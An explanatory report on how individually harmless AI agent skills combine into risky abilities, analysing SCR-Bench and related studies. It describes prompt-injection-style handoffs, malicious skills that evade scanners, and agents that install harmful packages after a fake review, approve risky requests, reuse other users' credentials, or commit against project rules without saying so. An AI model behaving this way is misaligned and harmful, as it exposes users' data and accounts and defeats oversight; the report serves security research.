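# Emergent capabilities from combining individually unremarkable agent skills

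## Agent skills, shared sessions and what counts as a new ability

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read and write files, run commands and call outside services while it works on a task a person has given it. A skill is a package of instructions, and often code, that an agent loads to do one kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or preparing a software release. People write skills for themselves and also publish them in registries, which are public catalogues from which users or agents can install them. An agent can hold many skills at once, but the people and programs that check skills for safety mostly examine them one at a time. This raises the question of emergent abilities, which is whether several skills, each harmless when examined alone, can together let an agent do something that none of them lets it do alone, and how often this happens.

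Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and a number of open-source projects soon adopted it, according to The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions*. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Microsoft's developer documentation page *Agent Skills* describes the same kind of package.

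### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the document that defines the standard, sets few requirements. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). Instructions follow, in any form the author likes. The author may also add scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data files. The scripts run like any other program, but the instructions have an effect only through the model that reads them, so the same instruction may change one model's behavior and not another's.

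Skills load in stages, which the standard calls progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. When a session starts, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The user then asks for something that involves a PDF, and Claude judges the skill relevant and opens its SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command. That file mentions a second one about forms, which Claude reads only if it needs to fill in a form. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. Claude can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context, the text that the model has in view.

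The stages are meant to reduce the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used. The specification estimates about 100 tokens for a name and description and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the main instructions. In tests reported in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), the stages reduced token use and improved both reliability and the choice of skills, but slowed responses.

An ability that needs two skills at once may fail to appear because the agent loaded only one of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) formally describes skill selection as a yes-or-no function of the request and one skill's name and description. The result doesn't depend on which other skills the agent has already loaded. In tests by researchers from UC Santa Barbara, MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, reported by The Decoder, only 49% of Claude runs loaded all the hand-picked skills available for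 a task, and 31% did once the researchers added irrelevant ones.

### Why skills in a session share everything

A shared session is one run of an agent in which all installed skills use the same context, files and permissions. This is the ordinary case because a skill has no process or account of its own. The agent reads the skill's text and runs its scripts, so the skill can reach whatever the agent can. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes a developer's coding agent as having access to files, credentials, package managers, the terminal and outside services. Developers set up this sharing explicitly on Anthropic's developer platform, where, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, they list the skills for a container, a sealed-off computing environment, and the skills run inside it.

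Skills also share a context. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual for skills in its coding agent Claude Code, explains that a loaded skill's instructions enter the conversation as a message and stay there through later turns. The agent therefore still has the first skill's text in its context when it uses a second.

A skill's header can list "allowed tools". In Claude Code, this list removes the permission prompt for the named tools during that turn, but every other tool remains callable. A separate field makes tools unavailable until the user's next message.

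*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user installs a research assistant that only reads files and, separately, a helper that only accesses the network. With both skills in one session, the agent can read a private file and send it out, even though no code in either skill connects the two. Wang and colleagues describe this fully shared arrangement as a common worst-case assumption and acknowledge that sandboxes, network allowlists and confirmation prompts can narrow it.

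Claude Code offers partial isolation. An author can mark a skill to run in a subagent, a second agent that starts without the conversation so far. But the subagent returns its result to the main conversation and edits the user's own files, where another skill can read the changes.

### Registries and review one skill at a time

Skill registries have grown much faster than anyone can review them. Help Net Security reports that one marketplace passed 40,000 listed skills within months of the format's appearance, most of them unvetted community contributions. The usual defence is a scanner that examines a package when the user installs it and returns a verdict of allow or block. Some scanners match known patterns in the files, some use a language model to assess them, and a few do both. Anthropic similarly advises users to install skills from trusted sources and to audit any others by reading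 their contents.

There are good reasons to review skills one at a time. Authors publish them individually, and most attacks caught so far were inside single packages. In one campaign, ClawHavoc, attackers planted more than 300 skills whose instructions told the agent to download a program that steals passwords. A registry's reviewers also can't know what else a user has installed, and there are far too many possible combinations to check. But Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that a reviewer who reads one package can't tell whether its output will later serve as another skill's input.

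*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that if two skills are safe together, each is safe alone, but that the converse fails. The paper gives each skill a space of capabilities. The combined space contains both original spaces plus the capabilities that use the two skills together. Those additional capabilities may be unsafe, and checks on single skills don't cover them. The proof assumes that adding a skill never removes a capability. Real agents can violate this assumption, because a useless skill can distract a model from work it could otherwise do.

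A skill is "individually safe" when it passes a stated check on its own, so the phrase has no clear meaning unless the check is named. Wang and colleagues check whether one skill combines certain powers, such as reading files and sending data out, and they warn that a skill which passes may still be malicious or insecure. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose work Help Net Security covers, rewrote malicious skills so that they looked harmless but worked as before, and the share caught by the best pattern-matching scanner fell from about 99% to roughly 10%. If a pair containing such a disguised skill does harm, the harm didn't emerge from the combination, because it was already in one skill and the check missed it.

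### Testing for an emergent ability

In this report, an emergent ability is something an agent can do with a set of skills but cannot do, or almost never does, with any one of them or with none. The model stays the same while the set of installed skills changes. Machine learning also uses "emergent" in another sense, which Wei and colleagues (2022) applied to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have.

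This is closer to the older sense of emergence, in which a whole does what its parts do not. Hammond and colleagues (2025) use that sense in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Their example joins narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals into one workflow, which might design dangerous compounds far beyond the ability of any one of them. They are writing about groups of AI systems rather than skills in one agent, and they call the whole subject quite speculative.

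To apply the definition to two skills, A and B, a tester fixes the model, the request and the permissions, then runs the request many times each with no skills installed, with A alone, with B alone and with both. The invented success rates below are for two agents that differ only in whether they have a shell, the command line through which an agent can run any program.

| Installed skills | Agent without a shell | Agent with a shell |
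| - | - | - |
| None | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| A alone | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B alone | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The interaction effect measures how far the result with both skills departs from what their separate contributions would lead one to expect:

I = p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + p(none)

For the agent without a shell, I = 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45. With no skills, the agent succeeds 0.10 of the time. Skill A alone adds 0.05 to that rate, and skill B alone adds 0.10. If those gains simply added up, the agent with both skills would succeed 0.25 of the time. It succeeds 0.70 of the time, which is 0.45 more. The formula adds the no-skill rate back because p(A) and p(B) each include it, so subtracting both removes it once too often.

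A positive I does not prove that an ability is new. Success rates of 0.40 with no skills, 0.50 with each skill alone and 0.80 with both give I = 0.20, but the skills only made the agent better at something it could already do. Even the table's rates of 0.10 to 0.20 are high for "almost never", and a tester ought to fix the threshold before running anything. The measure can also be negative at high success rates when neither skill interferes with the other. If an agent fails 40% of the time and each skill independently halves its failures, it fails 10% of the time with both, which gives I = −0.10.

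The estimate of I is also noisy because it combines four estimated rates, each with its own noise. With ten runs per condition, a rough 95% interval around 0.45 extends from just below zero to above 0.9. With fifty runs per condition, it narrows to about 0.24 to 0.66.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two single-skill conditions, even though dropping them would save money. The experiments compared agents with and without benign skills, over five models and three benchmarks. The skills improved performance on ordinary requests but also increased unsafe actions on harmful ones. A single skill can have this effect on its own, so a test that compared only "no skills" with "all skills" could not separate the effect of one skill from the effect of combining them.

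### The no-skill baseline

The condition with no skills matters most, as the table's second column shows. Both agents have a success rate of 0.70 with the two skills installed, so a tester who ran only that condition would report the same alarming figure for each. But the agent with a shell has a success rate of 0.68 with no skills installed, and its interaction effect is 0.01. An agent that can write and run a script already has file access and, unless someone has blocked it, a network connection, so two skills that provide these add little beyond convenience.

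The no-skill baseline is what the same agent does on the same request without skills, and measured baselines can be high. In tests The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4% of tasks without skills and 55.4% when the researchers loaded hand-picked skills. That gain somewhat overstates the skills' benefit, because for one task, finding flood days at river gauges, the three supplied skills nearly spelled out the answer. For a fixed harmful request, Wang and colleagues found that models complied most often with no skills installed.

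Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on the model. A stronger model may do unaided what a weaker one can do only with both skills, so the ability is not emergent for the stronger model even though the skills are the same. A claim of emergence therefore applies to a particular model with particular permissions, and it needs retesting when either changes.

### Reachable, activated, realised

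Studies of skill combinations report similar-looking percentages that measure different things, and three levels of evidence help to distinguish them. An outcome is reachable when the installed skills provide everything needed for it, activated when the agent links those pieces in a run, and realised when the outcome occurs. Suppose a user installs one skill that reads an expense ledger and another that sends messages. Leaking the ledger is then reachable. The leak is activated if the agent, asked for a monthly summary, passes the ledger's rows to the messaging skill with an outside address, and realised if they arrive there.

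Xie and colleagues write the last two levels as a product. For a given path through the skills and a given task, the risk is r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that harm follows if it does. If the agent takes the path in half of its runs and harm follows in 40% of those, the risk is 0.20. A trial counts as a success only when something changes in the simulated environment, so a model that only describes a dangerous action does not count. Wang and colleagues survey a registry and count pairs of skills whose combined powers match a prohibited pattern, which is evidence of reachability. Their trials with live models record the commands that a model issues but do not check whether a remote file arrived, so they show activation at most.

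Defences act at different levels. Keeping skills apart reduces what is reachable, a model's refusals lower *a*, and blocking a network connection lowers *q* even after the agent has issued the command. The weak skill selection described earlier also happens to lower activation. Developers are working to improve skill selection for ordinary reasons, and success would probably raise activation for harmful pairs as well as useful ones.

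## How harmless skills combine into an ability none of them has

Harmless skills can combine in at least five ways. Together they may complete a chain of steps that the agent rarely finishes otherwise. One skill's output may become another's target. One skill's verdict may make another's action look safe. The agent may treat a skill's advice as permission. One skill may change files or memory that another uses later. Some of these combinations give the agent an ability it lacked, while others only make it more likely to do what it already could.

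### Completing a chain of steps

Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent with no skills succeeds at each 10% of the time. Skill A raises the success rate on the first step to 90%, and skill B does the same for the second. If success at one step doesn't depend on success at the other, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the rates for the two steps.

| Installed skills | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole task |
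| - | - | - | - |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The interaction effect is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.64, even though each skill makes its own step nine times as likely to succeed whether or not the other is present. Adding the first skill raises the task's success rate from 1% to 9%, which is easy to overlook, and adding the second raises it from 9% to 81%. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the two skills had created something new.

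This happens with any two skills that improve different steps of one task. If skill A raises its step from a to a′, and skill B raises its step from b to b′, then

I = a′b′ − a′b − ab′ + ab = (a′ − a)(b′ − b)

The interaction effect in a chain is positive whenever both skills help, so one should expect it to be positive for two ordinary, useful skills.

Small samples make the jump in ability look more sudden than it is. A tester who runs the task ten times with skill A alone has a 39% chance of seeing no successes (0.91 to the tenth power). In longer chains, the effect also stays hidden until more skills are combined. With three steps and three such skills, the task succeeds 0.1% of the time with no skills, 0.9% with one, 8.1% with two and 72.9% with all three, so a tester who tried every pair and stopped there would have little reason for alarm.

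Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation about training in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* A model that succeeds at each of five steps 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time. The researchers count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, and as within its reach if the model succeeds at least once in eight attempts on average. The improved steps would move the problem from beyond the model to within its reach. The test for "beyond" is a bit loose, since a model with a 0.24% success rate would still solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about a quarter of the time.

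They also tested the idea by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems, rewarding correct answers, and then giving them problems that chained two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the chained problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. A high correlation shows that the product ranks the problems well, but the success rate it predicts for each problem could still be wrong. The experiment is better evidence for the multiplication rule than for any claim about skills, because training changes the model and installing a skill doesn't.

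Machine learning researchers have debated the same question about abilities that appear as models grow. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps might come from all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, because smoother measures of the same models improve gradually. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a case much like the two-step example. A regression fitted to smaller models predicted the accuracy of larger ones at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, a simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

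All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called it an incomplete explanation at best, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

An all-or-nothing score is often right for skills, because an expense ledger either reaches an outsider or doesn't. The rise from 9% to 81% therefore matters, even though it has an ordinary explanation. That explanation also means a tester could predict the pair's risk by measuring the two steps separately, which takes much less work than running every combination.

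That prediction assumes that each skill works as well alongside others as it does alone, and there is evidence that some don't. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of skills that do the same job in Claude Code. Adding a similar skill cut use of the installed one by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill, and task completion did not drop. In one run, the project's own skill forbade changes to the version-control history, but the agent used a similar skill instead, committed the work and didn't mention which skill it had followed. Even when the agent loads both skills, it may not combine them. In an example from *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), the model followed all six rules of one skill but only one rule of the other, which was the rule they shared.

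Adding a skill can therefore remove a restriction as well as add an ability. The similar skill would presumably have produced the unwanted commit when installed alone, so the commit isn't an emergent ability. But it means multiplying single-skill rates can give the wrong rate for a pair, and the error is most likely when the skills overlap.

### Path risk and the design of SCR-Bench

Calculations about chains of skills leave out the agent's choice, since an agent can have every skill it needs and never combine them. SCR-Bench, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues built for *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tries to measure both the skills and the choice to combine them.

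The analysis starts from a graph whose nodes are the skills available to the agent. An edge runs from one skill to another if something the first produces affects what the second receives, whether the agent invokes it, or how the agent judges it. The edges depend on the context, including the task, the session's memory and any intermediate results. In one task, for example, a reporting skill may report on the file names that an indexing skill produces, while in another those names are irrelevant to it. A registry alone is therefore not enough to draw the graph. A path is a sequence of skills joined by edges, and its risk is the product r = a × q given earlier, where a is activation and q is conditional harm.

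A path in a graph passes influence from one skill to the next, so it poorly represents outcomes that need several separate inputs at once. Some graph models handle these outcomes with rules that have several prerequisites.

Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the total risk from all paths of a given length. If there are N candidate paths and their average risk is r̄, then

R = 1 − (1 − r̄)^N

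With an average risk of one in a thousand and 1,000 candidate paths, R is about 63%. They offer this as a rough estimate and sensibly do not claim that real failures are independent. The same model decides on every path, so if it resists one harmful path, it may well resist similar ones, which would make the true R lower. The average risk also probably falls as a collection grows, because most added paths join skills that no task would use together.

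SCR-Bench tests three mechanisms, each in its own part. In capability flow, one skill finds the target of another's action. In trust transfer, a reviewing skill endorses an installation. In authorization confusion, advice influences an approval. The experiments used ten models, though not every model was tested on every part. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in the harmful outcome. For capability flow, it shows the runs with both skills and the Neutral prompt, which doesn't tell the agent to link the skills.

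| Model | Capability flow, both skills | Harmful installation, after endorsement | Risky approval, unrelated context | Risky approval, related context | Risky approval, strong advice |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | – | 2.9 | 10.2 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4 | 96.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
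| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0 | 97.8 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 100.0 | 19.4 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5 | – | 26.9 | 40.6 | 43.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3 | 81.9 | 88.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5 | – | 10.5 | 8.9 | 17.4 |
| GLM-5 | 26.4 | – | 20.1 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| Mean | 33.6 | 83.9 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 34.0 |

### One skill's output becomes another's target

An agent can pass data between skills that no one designed to work together. It runs one skill, reads the output, decides what to do next and may put part of that output into the next skill's input. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an agent-mediated handoff and gives four conditions for it. The second skill must accept the type of data that the first produces. The agent must be able to see the first skill's output,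 so data that stays in a skill's private storage doesn't count. The agent must also be able to supply the second skill's input. Finally, the packages must contain evidence that the agent can do both, because a guess from a skill's description isn't enough.

A handoff requires all four conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that an agent will make one. Passing a document to a summarizer meets all four and does no harm. Li and colleagues look for handoffs that bring private data or untrusted text to a dangerous operation, and they report 612 such chains among 13,598 skills that a registry had labeled clean. In one case, an agent using a skill that reads software projects found instructions in a public issue, then used another skill to install and run a project that an outsider had chosen without altering either skill. Li and colleagues say the agent checks whether it may use each skill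 but not whether it may use them in that sequence.

The capability-flow part of SCR-Bench tests this kind of handoff without an outsider's instructions. Each of its 150 cases pairs a read-only skill that finds information with a skill that can act, in areas such as access permissions, device control and network settings. The researchers ran each case five times under each of five conditions: a control, each skill alone, and both skills with either of two prompts. The Neutral prompt describes a legitimate task in ordinary language. The Explicit prompt checks that the chain can work at all by telling the agent to find a target with one skill and act on it with the other.

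Neither the control nor the discovery skill alone produced harmful outcomes in any of the nine models. The acting skill alone produced them in 1.4% of trials on average. Both skills together produced them in 33.6% of trials with the Neutral prompt and 35.9% with the Explicit one. These figures match the model averages in the paper's tables. The interaction effect for the Neutral prompt is therefore about 32 percentage points.

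The near-zero baselines are less informative than they look. A trial succeeds only if the discovery skill finds a target and the acting skill makes a change that affects that target. An agent with only one of the two skills can hardly meet that condition, whatever else it does. This scoring is right for detecting a handoff, because it excludes trials in which the agent used both skills without connecting them. But it doesn't show whether an agent with a shell could have found the target without the discovery skill, in which case that skill would have added only convenience.

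The mean also hides a large spread, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. All the models had the same skills and cases, so the outcomes were equally reachable for each. Even when the Explicit prompt asked for the chain, Opus 4.5 reached only 0.7%, while DeepSeek-V4 reached 92.5%. Opus 4.5 may have refused or failed for some other reason, but the scores can't show which because they measure the product r, not a and q separately.

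The two prompts gave similar results for most models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the main exception (30.0% Neutral, 41.9% Explicit). This similarity is probably the most worrying result in the benchmark, because models that would carry out the chain on request mostly also did so when the request only described an ordinary task.

### One skill's verdict makes another's action look safe

In the trust-transfer part, an agent decides whether to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. In one condition, the agent receives the request with no endorsement. In the other, a skill that appears to do security reviews first returns a favorable verdict, but doesn't install anything itself. Five models each made 401 installation decisions in each condition.

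Without the endorsement, four models never installed the harmful skill and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview installed it 22 times. With the endorsement, Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 each installed the skill all 401 times, Gemini 392 times, GPT-5.4 387 times and Opus 4.6 101 times.

The paper gives two main figures for this experiment. The abstract's "above 96.5% on four of five backends" is based on the rate for GPT-5.4, the least susceptible of the four models that nearly always gave way. The introduction's 83.89% is the mean of all five models, which Opus 4.6 lowers. The introduction says most models exceed this rate, which is true but makes an average sound like a threshold. The mean without an endorsement was 1.1%, so the average rise was 82.8 percentage points.

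A model's resistance to one mechanism is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain with the Neutral prompt but always accepted the endorsement. GPT-5.4 showed nearly the same contrast, at 4.4% and 96.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the agent generalizes from "this skill appears reviewed" to "this installation is legitimate". This explanation seems plausible. The inference is often reasonable in ordinary life, since people commission reviews in order to rely on them, but the agent has no good way to tell whether the review is competent.

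The experiment compared an endorsement with no endorsement, so it doesn't show that the verdict has to come from a skill. The same words from the user or a web page might have had the same effect.

### Advice read as permission

The authorization-confusion part tests whether information that grants no permission can make an agent more likely to approve a risky request. Its 118 cases cover decisions in security, privacy, finance, human resources, supply chains and operational safety. In the main results, the average rate of risky approvals across ten models was 15.7% when the context contained unrelated text, 27.0% when it contained ordinary text about the task, and 34.0% when it contained strong advice from an upstream skill that did not amount to formal authorization.

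The abstract reports the first of these increases as 71.8%. That is the relative increase from 15.7% to 27.0%, and the absolute rise is 11.3 percentage points. More importantly, the condition that produced it contained no skill output. The paper defines the related context as only a task description, with no findings, advice or approval, and no specified path between skills. The 71.8% is therefore evidence that relevant context makes models approve more, but it isn't evidence about combining skills.

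The further rise of about 7 points, from 27.0% to 34.0%, could more fairly be attributed to a skill. But these two conditions also differ in another way, because the strong-advice condition specified a path from one skill to the next.

An appendix gives a better test, on the 52 cases that passed a stricter audit. It adds a condition in which the upstream skill reported plain findings or a weak risk assessment without the language of approval.

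| Context | Mean risky approvals, 52 cases |
| - | - |
| Unrelated | 14.6% |
| Related task description | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from a skill | 18.4% |
| Strong advice from a skill | 39.6% |

In all ten models, plain findings led to fewer risky approvals than the related task description did. In four of them (GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1), the rate was also lower than with unrelated text. Strong advice raised the rate again, to slightly above the level for the task description. So the wording of a skill's output matters a great deal, and a skill that sticks to findings may make an agent more careful. Because there were only 52 cases, all selected by the audit, the exact sizes of these differences are less reliable than their direction.

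### Changes to shared files and memory

Skills can also combine without running back to back. A skill that saves notes today can affect a skill that logs in to an account next week, if both use the same memory. The most careful measurements of this effect come from users who share an agent's memory, but skills would affect each other through shared memory in the same way.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store login details from many people. Harm can occur without an attacker when the agent saves a password while working for one person and later retrieves it while working for another. The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and measured how often another user's credential entered the agent's prompt, how often the agent then acted in that user's account, and how often the account then changed. The probability of harm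 is the product of these three rates, each conditional on the event before it. This is path risk with an added first factor, the probability that the credential enters the prompt.

When an agent drew on a store of 763 past logins, its prompt contained another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. But agents rarely used these credentials. DeepSeek's model acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they stated facts about the current user. Counting only exposure would have made almost every shared store look dangerous.

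To create the worst conditions they could, the researchers then removed the user's own credential for one app, put in another person's valid one, and worded it as the user's record. Seven models each used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 runs. When the researchers put the user's own credential back beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and to none for Claude Sonnet 5. According to So and colleagues, this test was meant to expose the effect of wording and does not estimate how common misuse is.

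Writing the owner's name into each line of memory had a similarly large effect, reducing misuse from 92 runs to one across 305 paired runs. When the memory contained no errors, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with this protection. The protection also depends on the name being right, since writing in the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse. The benchmark's success test would have missed some of the harm, because 29 runs passed it while the agent was using another person's login.

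Other work finds that stored material can cause trouble by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe unintentional contamination between users whose agents share state. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested were susceptible to contamination from state that persists across sessions, at rates from 20% to 100%. Injected facts that conflicted with a model's training tended to correct themselves, but other kinds of contamination behaved differently.

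Tests of skills may need to cover more than one session, because the effects of a skill that writes to memory can combine with those of a skill the user installs later.

### New abilities and greater willingness

One way to tell whether combining skills gave an agent an ability or changed its willingness is to ask whether it could have done the same thing without the combination if someone with the authority to do so had plainly told it to. If it could, the skills changed its willingness.

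By this test, trust transfer adds no ability, because the marketplace was there in both conditions and the reviewing skill supplied no new tool. Neither does advice read as permission, because an agent that can refuse a request can also approve it. Completing a chain and supplying a target do add abilities, at least for agents that lack a general tool such as a shell. Shared memory may or may not add one. A stored password gives the agent access it didn't have, and in the experiments by So and colleagues, the agent never acted in another person's account in the 500 runs without memory. The wording around the password affects only whether the agent uses it.

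One could object that this distinction doesn't matter in practice, since a harmful installation does the same damage whatever caused it. The distinction also isn't part of the definition of an emergent ability, which includes things that an agent "almost never does" without the combination. Opus 4.5 went from 0 to 401 installations out of 401, so its behavior meets that definition.

Whether a skill supplies a missing approval or a missing ability affects who gains from the combination and what would prevent it. Someone who controls an agent and wants it to install a harmful package gains little from a reviewing skill, because they can vouch for the package themselves. The danger is to honest users, and a rule that only the user can approve an installation would remove most of it. A skill that supplies a missing ability also helps malicious users. An approval rule wouldn't stop them, but restricting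 the skills or the permissions might.

Trust transfer adds no new abilities, so its 83.9%, compared with 33.6% for capability flow, doesn't make it the stronger source of them. Whether a model uses an added ability still depends on its willingness, as the range from 0% to 91.5% for capability flow shows. Wang and colleagues likewise concluded that the skills determine what is possible and the model's disposition determines whether it happens, based on the control mentioned earlier, in which models complied most often (17 times out of 18) with no skills installed.

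SCR-Bench could separate the two more cleanly by adding a condition to the trust-transfer part in which the user says they have reviewed the package and want it installed, and no reviewing skill is present. If the models installed the package about as often as they did after the skill's endorsement, that would suggest the skill contributed only a reassuring statement.

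## Whether combined skills make agents better at ordinary tasks

The effects of combining skills are easier to study in ordinary work, because an agent rarely has a reason to refuse to fix a bug or analyse a spreadsheet, and a program can check whether the result is right. If combinations often create new abilities, there should be some tasks that an agent completes with several skills but fails with any one of them. In experiments from 2026, well-chosen sets of skills helped a great deal, but extra skills could undo much of the benefit. These experiments mostly don't show whether the gain comes from the combination, because almost none of them tested the skills one at a time.

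### Gains from hand-picked sets

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight domains, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task comes with skills that a human contributor chose for it and a program that marks the result as pass or fail. The researchers tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each pairing attempted every task three times with no skills and three times with the task's full set. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, and every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

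On some tasks the change looks like a new ability. The design gives 54 runs per task in each condition. The published rates imply that agents passed a task about replaying a language model's cache once without skills and 51 times with them. On a task about detecting network intrusions, passes rose from 0 to 44. But a single skill may explain jumps like these. On a flood-risk task, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%, and the researchers credit a skill that named the standard statistical method for estimating flood frequency.

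They also grouped the tasks by the number of skills supplied.

| Skills supplied | No skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Tasks |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 | 23 |
| 2–3 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 | 43 |
| 4 or more | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 | 21 |

The gain may be smaller in the last row because large skill sets overload the agent or give it conflicting guidance, as the researchers suggest. The three groups have similar pass rates without skills, so the last group's tasks weren't noticeably harder to begin with. But the groups contain different tasks, and a task that needs four kinds of expertise may have more ways to fail even when every skill helps. Testing the same tasks with fewer skills would separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't do that.

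### When the agent has to choose and find its skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 real skills from open-source repositories for *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, the study The Decoder reported. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions, which varied how the agent got its skills. In the distractor condition, the agent had the hand-picked skills plus others from the collection, five in total. In the two search conditions, it searched the whole collection for five skills. The table gives pass rates in percent, with one figure missing because the paper's text doesn't state it.

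| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
| - | - | - | - |
| Hand-picked skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Hand-picked skills, agent chooses which to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Hand-picked skills plus distractors | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Agent searches, hand-picked skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches, hand-picked skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
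| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Hand-picked skills raised Claude's score by 20.0 points at best. That gain fell by 4.2 points when Claude chose which skills to use, by another 7.7 when distractors were added, by 3.4 when it had to search for skills, and by 1.7 when the collection no longer included the hand-picked skills, leaving a gain of 3.0 points. Adding distractors caused the largest drop, even though every useful skill was still available.

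The overall decline is clear, but the individual steps are less certain. Each condition has 252 runs per model, so the difference between two of Claude's rates has a rough 95% interval of about 9 points either way. Running the same tasks in both conditions probably narrows it. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, because Kimi and Qwen fell below their no-skill baselines in the hardest condition. But Kimi fell short by about five runs out of 252 and Qwen by about two, which is too few to show harm.

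### Why adding a skill can lower success

One cause is that the agent picks the wrong skills. The names and descriptions it chooses from often leave out what distinguishes one skill from another. *SkillRouter* (2026) found that hiding the full text of skills cut the accuracy of systems that choose among them by 37 to 44 points. The Decoder describes tests by the software company Vercel in which the agent did not open the available skill in 56% of cases. The agent's pass rate was 100% with a plain instruction file always in its context, compared with at most 79% using skills.

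SkillsBench, however, reports that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. The two studies used different models and harnesses, and they also counted different things. SkillsBench counts a run if the agent reads or invokes any skill supplied with the task, while the 49% figure for Claude in the study by Liu and colleagues counts only runs that loaded every supplied skill. Claude loaded at least one skill in 62% of runs. The stricter measure matters more for combinations, since an agent that opens only two of three necessary skills can't complete the chain.

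Telling Kimi to load every skill made no difference to its pass rate. When it could choose, it opened at least one skill in 86% of runs.

A second cause is conflicting instructions. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) notes that skills that each suit a request may still be redundant, contradictory or impossible to use together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which studies language models rather than agents, likewise concludes that proficiency at two skills doesn't make them compatible. Skills can conflict with each other, as in the earlier example of an agent committing work against the project's rules, or with what the model would have done anyway. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did worse with skills. Some of these skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, others replaced a good approach the model would have used, and others led the agent to a tool it couldn't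 debug. The largest of these losses was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of the 13 may be due to chance. *SkillNet* (2026) reports similar losses across whole domains (6.2 points in academic research and 4.2 in business compliance) and suggests that rigid procedures narrow the agent's search too early.

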